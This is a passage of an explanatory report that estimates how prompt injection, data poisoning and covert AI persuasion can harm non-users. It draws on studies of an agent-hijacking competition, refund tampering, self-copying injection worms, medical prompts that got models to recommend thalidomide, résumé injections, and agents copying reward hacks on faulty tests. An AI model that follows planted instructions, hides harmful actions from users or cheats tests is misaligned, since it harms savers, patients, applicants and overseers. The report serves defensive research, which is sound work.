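Expected harm = attempts × P(harm) × people reached × loss per person

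Here "people reached" is the average number who come into contact with the output if it gets out at all.

### A worked example

Take the financial news site and its false report about the building society, and count only the penalties that savers pay for closing fixed-term accounts early. **Every input in this table is invented:**

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 200 |
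| The model follows the hidden instruction | 10% |
| It then writes a false report that is clear enough to alarm savers | 50% |
| The site publishes the report | 20% |
| A saver who reads it closes an account because of it | 1% |
| Savers who read each published report | 3,000 |
| Penalty per saver | £150 |

The four percentages multiply to 0.0001, so one attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of harming a particular saver. The site still publishes two false reports in an average year, and each one leads 30 savers to close their accounts. The expected loss is 200 × 0.0001 × 3,000 × £150, or £9,000 a year.

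Suppose the site has an editor check every alarming report against a second source, and the chance of publication falls from 20% to 5%. The expected loss then falls by three quarters, to £2,250. Making the model four times harder to deceive would have the same effect, and so would a prompt public denial from the building society if it reduced the savers' response from 1% to 0.25%. The building society could issue that denial without access to the news site's model.

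Errors multiply in the same way. If each of the four percentages could be double or half its value in the table, the expected loss could be anywhere from about £560 to £144,000. Knowing one link precisely also helps little if another is a guess. Even with an excellent laboratory measurement of the first link, the estimate would be uncertain by a factor of ten if nobody knew whether 1% or 10% of savers would respond.

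### When the product misleads

The product covers a single path, but one attack can harm people along several. Suppose the false report leads 30 savers to pay penalties and 30 to lose a day's wages while they queue at a branch. An analyst can add the two losses to get the total cost, but adding the numbers of people can count some of them twice. If the same 30 savers paid penalties and queued, the report harmed 30 people, not 60.

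Counting one event as two links makes the estimate too low, and this is easy to do with integrity and controllability in the AI Security Map. If the first link already guarantees the second, an analyst who guesses 50% for the second will wrongly halve the result. This error is more likely in long chains, which can make a harm seem less probable just because someone has described it in more detail.

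**Feedback** causes a different problem because a loop, unlike a chain with four links, may never end. Suppose other news sites' models summarise the first site's false report. If each report leads to an average of *r* new ones, every original report results in 1/(1 − *r*) reports in total. That is two reports when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. With ten reports, the expected loss would rise from £9,000 to £90,000 if every copy reached another 3,000 savers. When *r* is 1 or more, the formula no longer works, and the report can keep spreading until someone intervenes or there are no sites left to copy it.

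An attacker may be able to create such a loop deliberately. ATLAS includes self-replicating prompts, injections that make a model repeat them in its output so that the next model to read the output receives them too. MITRE labels the technique "demonstrated".

The product also doesn't show the risk of **correlated failure**, in which many systems fail together because they have something in common. Suppose an attacker tries the same trick on 100 news sites. With the table's invented percentages, each site has a 1% chance of publishing the false report, so on average one will publish it. If the sites use unrelated models that fail independently, the chance that ten or more publish it is less than one in ten million.

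If all 100 sites use the same model, the trick may work on all of them or none. Suppose it has a 10% chance of working, and that when it does, each site separately has a 10% chance of writing and publishing a clear false report. The average number of sites that publish the report is still one, but the chance that ten or more do is now about one in 18.

So far the expected loss is unchanged, and only the risk of a very bad day has grown. In practice the expected loss would probably grow too. A saver who doubts the first report may see the same story on a second site and take it as confirmation. A building society might also cope easily with 30 withdrawals a day for ten days, but struggle with the crowd that forms when ten sites carry the story at once.

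Using different models reduces this danger but may not remove it. MITRE notes that different language models have produced the same hallucinations. If several models invent the same name for a piece of software, an attacker can publish a harmful program under that name and reach programmers who use any of those models. ATLAS also describes attackers who develop an attack on a model they fully control and then use it on a similar model they can't inspect, but it lists this method only for predictive AI, such as image classifiers.

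Finally, the formula treats the number of attempts and the success rate as fixed, but **attackers adapt**. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by learning from each failure. MITRE describes people refining jailbreak prompts until they succeed, and Kim and colleagues report that attacks adapted to a particular defence often get past models trained to detect malicious text. A success rate from a fixed set of test prompts is therefore closer to a minimum than to a forecast of what a determined attacker would achieve.

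Attackers can also change targets. In the worked example, the editor's check cuts the expected loss by £6,750 a year, assuming the attackers keep making the same 200 attempts on the same site. If they moved to a site with no editor, some of that loss would fall on that site's readers instead.

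## Laboratory tests of attacks and of their spread between AI agents

Laboratory tests mostly cover the first two steps of the chain, in which an attack takes hold and the system then does something harmful. Researchers can repeat both steps thousands of times in a closed environment without hurting anyone. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system do what the attacker wants. This rate depends heavily on who is attacking, how often they may try and what counts as a success.

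### A public hacking competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the competition over three weeks with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the time.

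Each of the 41 scenarios starts partway through an ordinary task. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Eighteen scenarios use agents that call tools, such as shopping or healthcare software, 15 use coding agents, and eight use agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

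In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. Concealment also matters to people outside the system. If the hotel's purchasing agent cancels the laundry's order and then reports nothing unusual, nobody at the hotel will know to correct the mistake.

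Each of the 13 models failed against some attacks. Excluding four scenarios from a preliminary round, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the remaining 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

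Agents that call tools were hijacked most often, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate may be lower because they based those scenarios on real transcripts, which may look more like the material developers use in safety training. Some models differed a lot from these averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate for computer use was 16.2%, nearly double its rate for tools.

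More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between the science score and the attack success rate was weak and could easily be due to chance. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are.

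### Attacks that work on several models

To see how well attacks transfer between models, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful ones on all 13 models and two others. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

Attacks that had beaten a resistant model often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was rarely true. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who defeats the most resistant model therefore has a good chance of defeating the others with the same attack.

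One participant's group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In these attacks, the participant told the agent that it was inside a simulation and showed it a fake control panel. Changing a few words was enough to adapt the attack to another scenario.

Attacks probably transfer between models a little less easily than these results suggest, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to the next. Some attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had worked on before.

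### Tampering with a task

In most tests, the planted text gives the agent a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that instead change the result of the agent's original task. In one example, a marketplace's agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence falsely states that the policy adds a $175 repair cost, which would raise the refund to $1,074.99.

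An agent that accepts this claim still settles the dispute with the right tool, but pays the wrong amount. If the seller has to fund the refund, the seller is $175 worse off despite never having used the agent.

The buyer's claim contains no instruction, so a definition of prompt injection based on commands would miss it. Zhang and colleagues instead count planted content as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. A buyer has the authority to say why they want a refund, but not what refund the rules allow. A lie about the reason is misinformation, which the agent would need independent evidence to detect.

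The researchers wrote 90 cases set in an office, a software project and a marketplace. For each, they wrote several attacks meant to cause the same harmful result by different means, such as a false rule or a false statement about what the system can do. On average, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time against five models with no added defence. The rate was 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1.

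Attacks that invented a rule worked 21.2% of the time, compared with 15.0% for attacks that directly stated the outcome the attacker wanted, as most earlier tests do. A model that resists obvious commands may therefore be less safe than its score suggests. However, the 17% figure applies only when the agent reaches the decision the attacker had in mind, and a real buyer would not know exactly what the marketplace would ask its agent to do.

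### Results for newer models

The models in the competition are now several generations old. Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards, some of which include a Gray Swan benchmark that replays attacks from its competitions. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in September. Each figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged across scenarios.

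| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%. Google's figure also comes from Anthropic's card, and VentureBeat reports that Google's own card for Gemini 3 gives no absolute success rates.

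The comparison is inexact, partly because the two cards use slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks. Gray Swan also tested Astra with its safeguards on, but tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection. The Claude models did have filters that pass some risky requests to an older model, and about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs ended up with that model. Anthropic found similarly low attack success rates on both models.

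Nobody designed the benchmark's attacks for Fable 5.1. Anthropic leaves out the models that participants attacked in the competitions, which usually do worse because some of the attacks were written for them. This is fairer to the older models, but a low rate of successful attacks still only shows that a model resists attacks people developed against other models.

The benchmark also changes, so scores from different months may not be comparable. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Opus 5 scored 2.0% after 15 attempts when Anthropic released it. In the September card, which adds nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the same model scores 4.8%.

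Astra did better in OpenAI's internal tests, where 0.21% of indirect injections succeeded, down from 3.77% for its predecessor. The attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. The Gray Swan result is a more independent check and gives more reason for concern.

Agents that read outside material remain harder to defend. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed to it directly, but failed more often when the attack arrived through tools and external content. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 web browser scenarios, though that result is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% on scenarios of the same kind.

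### One model with six success rates

Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 vary widely with the test. The figures in the table come from Dziemian and colleagues and from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reports another Gray Swan test.

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Reruns of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
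| One attempt with a "very strong" attack | 4.7% |
| At least one success in ten such attempts | 33.6% |
| Competition scenarios broken at least once | 35.1% |
| At least one success in 100 such attempts | 63% |

The 0.5% includes every half-formed idea that a participant tried and abandoned, so it would be a poor estimate of what a skilled attacker achieves with a finished attack. The last three rows are more useful for a company that wants to know whether a determined attacker can get in at all.

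In other ways, even the 0.5% rate is too high an estimate for ordinary use. The participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, they knew which harmful action to aim for, and the organisers guaranteed that the agent would read their text. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page usually has none of these advantages, and most agents may never visit the page. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn, and warn against treating them as the frequency of attacks in the world.

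Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt, one of those emails would succeed on average.

Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 86% after only ten. Attacks probably succeed easily in some scenarios and almost never in others, so an attacker would gain more by changing targets than by trying again.

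Most tests also end too soon to catch slow attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave the attacker no chance to respond to what the agent did. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. An attacker might plant a false entry in an agent's memory that does nothing until an unrelated task weeks later. In one experiment Chu cites, attackers using only ordinary queries planted such entries 98.2% of the time. That figure does not measure any harm that followed.

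A test that measures only the agent's behaviour can also miss harm. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a seller planted text that led a shopping or planning assistant to favour the seller's product. The seller knew nothing about the user, but the assistant supplied personal reasons to choose the product, using information it was allowed to see. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the share of simulated users who chose the product rose by an average of 77, 47 or 34 percentage points, depending on the test environment.

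Such a recommendation may contain nothing false, and the assistant stays within its permissions, so a test for forbidden actions would find no problem even though a rival seller could lose the sale. Language models played all the customers, so the study cannot show how many real people would have taken the advice.

### What 250 poisoned documents can do

Data poisoning corrupts a model through its training data, before anyone uses it. In an October 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration involving Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but only to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

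Writing gibberish is about as simple as a hidden behaviour can be, and it is easy to notice. If the financial news site's model started writing gibberish, the site would lose a useful tool for a while, but no saver would rush to withdraw money because of it. To cause a run on the building society, an attacker would need the model to write a believable false report about one particular company, and only at the right moment. The study does not show that 250 documents would be enough for this.

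The attacker would also have to get the trigger phrase into the finished model's input, and the hidden behaviour would have to survive later training. Later training removed most of the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted, but the command-running behaviour in Hu and colleagues' agents survived.

### Injections that copy themselves

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described an email worm as a possibility. By 2024, researchers had used injections to create worms that spread across networks of agents, as Dziemian and colleagues note. These demonstrations showed that the mechanism can work, but not how far a worm would spread among today's models.

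As with the copied news reports, the worm's spread depends on *r*, the average number of new copies that each copy leads to. If each infected message reaches *n* other assistants, and each assistant has a probability *p* of obeying the text and passing it on, then *r* = *n* × *p*. To keep the worm going, *r* must be above 1, so each message would have to reach more than 1,000 assistants if *p* is 0.1%, or more than 20 if *p* is 5%.

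*p* is unlikely to be the same everywhere. An attack that works reliably on one model but fails on another could spread quickly through a company that uses the first model and not spread at all in a company that uses the second, and an average across models would predict neither result.

OpenAI's September card includes a test of the first step. Researchers gave agents a browsing task on a computer with no internet connection and access only to a simulated message board. Existing posts on the board urged the agents to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

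OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. The test also covers only whether an agent follows a post it reads on the board. To estimate *r*, researchers would also need to know how often an agent that follows a post passes it on, and how many others read the result.

There is little research on this kind of spread. Chu sorted the surveyed papers by the part of the system under attack and by how long the attack takes. Only nine of the 144 entries involved slow or dormant attacks on agents' coordination, wider software ecosystem or governance. No one else checked the sorting, so the exact number is less reliable than the general pattern.

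### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how reward hacking spreads between agents. The study involved no attacker, so it shows that behaviour can spread, but not that someone could spread a behaviour of their choice or that an injection would spread the same way.

The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, and no correct solution could pass it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test. It cheated if it broke its instructions by writing code designed to pass that test.

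Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to a single sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

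In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record as examples of code that passes the test, and 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat there cheated anyway.

Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copied the code. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the record may give agents a method that works. Both probably contribute. Agents copied the same code at different rates when only the label changed, which supports the first explanation. The second would explain why so many agents copied code marked as rejected. If the method matters more than the label, cheating may spread less in work where honest solutions also succeed.

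Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%.

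Agents did not always keep cheating. When agents in the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a separate experiment, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

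Models also varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the ranking may depend on the setting, because other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so how often this happens in real companies is still unknown.

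The danger to people outside the system is that a group of agents could approve software that passes its tests but does not work. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this, because the same model behaved well alone but badly in a team.

### What defences achieve, and what they cost

A defence can try to stop the model from following planted text, or it can limit the harm if the model does follow it. Researchers judge both kinds by how many attacks still succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. They count completed tasks because an agent could stop every attack by refusing to do anything, which would make it useless.

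*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that keeps untrusted text away from the main agent. If the hotel's main agent needs a supplier's phone number from a web page, it first specifies that it will accept only a name and a number. A temporary worker agent then reads the page and returns only those two items. If the worker tries to do something with outside effects, such as sending a message, a separate model that has not seen the page decides whether to allow it.

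In a standard test with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, this defense cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 30.7% to 0.8%. The agent also completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks, 64.4% compared with 63.5%, perhaps because it had less irrelevant text to process. Isolation without the other checks reduced the attack success rate to 2.2%, but the agent then completed only 56.1% of its tasks.

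This test, where the planted text gives the agent a new task, and Zhang and colleagues' test of tampering both include several other defences. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | How it works | New-task attacks | Tampering attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7% / 63.5% | 17.0% / 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 35.2% / 59.9% | 15.6% / 98.7% |
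| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 14.7% / 63.2% | 10.4% / 98.5% |
| Progent | Restricts which tool calls the agent can make | 7.2% / 63.4% | 15.4% / 74.9% |
| DRIFT | Removes suspicious text and checks actions against a plan | 1.3% / 58.5% | 7.0% / 88.9% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from and restricts its use | 0.0% / 30.0% | 1.3% / 13.3% |

The two tests use different models and tasks, so each defence is best compared with the "None" row in the same column. Progent stopped about three quarters of the new-task attacks but less than a tenth of the tampering. It restricts the agent to the tools a task needs, and a tampered refund uses one of those tools. CaMeL was effective in both tests, but it removed most of the agent's usefulness.

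Zhang and colleagues did not test AgentSys, but it may have a similar weakness, because an inflated refund is still a valid number and would fit the format the main agent specified. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that text fields can still carry the attacker's words. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking each important value against its source, so that the agent could take a refund amount only from the order record.

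Dziemian and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys against some adaptive attacks and found that it still performed well, but they chose those attacks themselves.

A simpler protection is to make the agent ask a person before it does anything important. OpenAI tested such a policy in simulated workplaces with many ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions but no attacker. The policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%. For Astra, which made fewer mistakes to begin with, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while data leaks hardly changed.

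How well the policy works depends on the person who answers. A hotel manager would probably notice a request to cancel the laundry's order, but a marketplace employee who sees a proposed refund of $1,074.99 has no reason to object unless they open the order record.

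## Experiments on people who receive or are judged by manipulated output

The last two links in the chain, in which harmful output reaches a non-user and then harms them, depend on what people do. For example, a saver has to read and believe a false report, or an employer has to rely on a manipulated ranking when choosing whom to interview.

### Eight weeks of covert steering

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, they changed the chatbot's standing instructions for one group so that it argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so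 only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about personal finances. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot during this period, and one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

At the end, everyone answered three questions on the subject, including whether they supported a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert steering had moved the answers by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The one open conversation had moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the $1,500 payment, covert steering would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The true effect of covert steering on that vote could easily be zero, although there was a small detectable effect across the three questions combined.

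The open conversation was about ten times as effective as the covert steering, partly because the covert message often didn't reach people. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of the steered group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The steering raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.068 on the people it reached, so failing to reach the others roughly halved the overall effect.

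Even 0.068 is only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the message must have been weaker too. The chatbot typically spent 54 words on basic income in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. People who had an opening in the last 24 hours moved about three times as far as the group as a whole, so some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. But those people weren't chosen at random and may have differed in other ways.

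Velez and colleagues had in mind a company that quietly alters its own chatbot. An attacker who took over the chatbot's standing instructions would have equally few openings to steer users, but less reason to be careful. Participants rated the steered chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which would worry a company that needs customers but would not hurt an attacker until somebody investigated.

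Indirect prompt injection might also avoid the shortage of openings. If an attacker hides text on a page about a building society, the assistant reads it when somebody asks about that building society. Such an attack would reach few people, but they would already be interested. Shoppers are similar, since they expect an assistant to discuss products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of participants chose a promoted product when a chatbot pushed it under a "Sponsored" label. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% still did. Concealment reduced the chatbot's effect, but by far less than in the political experiment.

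### How persuasive a hijacked assistant could be

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much persuasive conversations change people's views. In three of their four experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat on a neutral topic.

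The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

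The most useful finding for an attacker is that false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. An attacker who made an assistant argue from invented facts could therefore expect most users not to notice.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. The result shows that the AI could change what people did as well as what they told a researcher, although giving away part of a small bonus is very different from giving away savings.

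These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. An attacker would therefore have to repeat the effort to change how people vote next year, but not to get them to withdraw money this afternoon. Fading also makes the 21-point and 1-point figures harder to compare, because Velez and colleagues measured the larger one immediately after the conversation.

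The researchers paid people to have the conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Both teams also measured opinions about policies, whereas the savers in the building society example would only have to believe one false statement about an event. It might be easier to make people believe a short factual claim than to change their political opinions, but neither team tested this.

### When a user passes the output on

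All of these participants talked to the AI themselves. A non-user sees only what somebody else forwards, publishes or repeats, and that person may correct or discard the output first. No published trial appears to have tested the whole sequence, where an attacker manipulates an assistant, its user passes on the result, and a third person who never saw the system reacts to it. The few experiments on second-hand exposure involve AI that nobody has attacked.

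Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiments in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked people in the UK to write a paragraph giving their opinion on a political question, then gave them an AI version and asked them to edit it until it reflected their view. In the main study, writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of the changes were small. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time.

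The researchers then showed the AI-assisted and human paragraphs to other people without mentioning AI. The AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem more confident and more extreme in their opinions. In a later experiment with 7,996 readers, they also moved readers' own opinions 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than the human paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had changed this least. In another experiment, readers had 20p to divide between themselves and a paragraph's writer, who might return some of it with a profit. They gave about 1.6p more to writers who had used AI.

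So AI output can affect people who never saw the system, and having a user approve it first is a weak safeguard. Most writers said they did not want AI to make their opinions look more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that did so. Warning them about this did not make them edit more. But a shift in tone is harder to spot than a false claim that a building society is about to freeze withdrawals, and the writers had little to lose. An editor at a financial news site would probably check more carefully, although nobody has measured how much more.

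Text can also pass through several AI systems before a person reads it. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes experiments in which models retold a text 100 times, losing facts and expressions of uncertainty. The researchers then compared how people judged the originals and the retold versions, with about 200 participants for each of five kinds of content. Such losses could make an attack worse without further work by the attacker. For example, a planted report that a building society "may" freeze withdrawals would be more alarming without the "may".

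A conversation with a chatbot can affect how people treat the next person they talk to, as Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. Their 83 participants discussed economic growth and the environment with a chatbot and then with a human. Those whose chatbot had always agreed with them expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with the human, compared with 31% for those whose chatbot had always disagreed. But the human was a member of the research team following a script, so the experiment cannot show whether an opinion people picked up from a chatbot would spread to someone else.

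Bystanders can sometimes see a chatbot's output without the user passing it on. *Asking Grok* (2026) analyses 169,137 exchanges in which people on the social network X asked the chatbot Grok questions in public, where other users could read the answers. The records don't show how those other users reacted.

### Dangerous medical advice

When someone uses an AI system to make a decision about another person, an attacker has to deceive only the system and whoever relies on it. Medicine is an obvious concern because patients may not know that their doctor has consulted a model. But most of the evidence is about whether the model gives bad advice, not whether anyone follows it.

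*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) describes 216 simulated conversations between a patient and a model, using 12 scenarios and three small commercial models. In half of the conversations, the researchers inserted hidden instructions into the patient's message. Some instructions drew on details of the patient's case, while others cited invented studies and guidelines. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model recommended an unsafe treatment in its main reply.

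The bad recommendation appeared in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations (94.4%), compared with 3.7% of the others. Two replies later, it was still there in 69.4% of the manipulated conversations. The team also tested one scenario, involving a pregnant woman with nausea, on three leading models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 14 of 15 attempts, the models recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

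These rates are far higher than those in the hacking competition, but the attacker here had much more power. The test simulates malicious code in the patient's browser that rewrites messages before the model receives them, whereas most indirect injections have to be placed in a web page or document. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

No people took part, so the study does not measure how many patients would take the drug. Thalidomide normally requires a prescription, so a doctor and a pharmacist have a chance to stop it. The attacks also promoted red ginseng, which patients can buy in a shop, to people with conditions such as diabetes and cancer. The ginseng attacks worked in all 45 attempts, and the advice persisted in 41. Patients may therefore be more likely to follow a less shocking recommendation, even if it does less damage.

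In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the simulated patient was also the system's user. The patient is not a user when a hospital runs the model, as in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, which concerns models that interpret medical images. In that case the attack succeeds only if a clinician accepts the manipulated advice, and Lee and colleagues did not test whether clinicians would.

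### How an honest applicant loses an interview

Companies increasingly use language models for the initial screening of job applications, according to *ResumeShield* (2026). In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much an applicant could gain by adding a sentence to a résumé. They asked two models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job that required five years' experience. In one version, five applicants had ten years' experience and the other five had only the minimum.

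The added sentence either praised the applicant or told the model to rate that applicant above everyone else. This is how many places a less experienced applicant gained on average when nobody else cheated:

| Model | Sentence of praise | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Suppose the employer interviews the top three. Without manipulation, the model puts the five experienced applicants in the top five places, and an honest applicant with ten years' experience comes third. Another applicant, with five years' experience, is eighth. He adds the instruction, and DeepSeek moves him up by the average of 6.5 places, to first or second. The honest applicant, who never used the model and was told nothing false, drops to fourth and gets no interview.

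With GPT-4o-mini, the instruction raised résumés like the cheat's in only 45.6% of rounds. The average rise across all rounds was 2.6 places, which would leave him in fifth or sixth and the shortlist unchanged. But if the instruction made no difference in the other rounds, the average rise when it worked was nearly six places, which would again put him in the top three. The honest applicant would then lose her interview in some rounds and keep it in others.

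Baxi and colleagues measured only rankings, so the shortlist of three was not part of their experiment. They also did not model interviews, human review or the effect on applicants who don't cheat. Part of that last effect can still be inferred, because one applicant can rise in a ranking only if others fall.

When all ten applicants are equally qualified, the loss is harder to see because nobody could identify which of the others would have been invited if one applicant hadn't cheated. Each would normally have a 30% chance of getting one of the three interviews. On DeepSeek, a cheat in such a pool gained about four places and usually finished near the top. If the cheat always gets an interview, the other nine share the remaining two, and their chances fall to about 22% each.

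The advantage shrank as more applicants cheated, and it almost vanished on DeepSeek once about 80% of them did. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined about 197,000 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injections in roughly 1%. Cheating is still rare in practice, then, which is when Baxi and colleagues found that it helps an applicant most.

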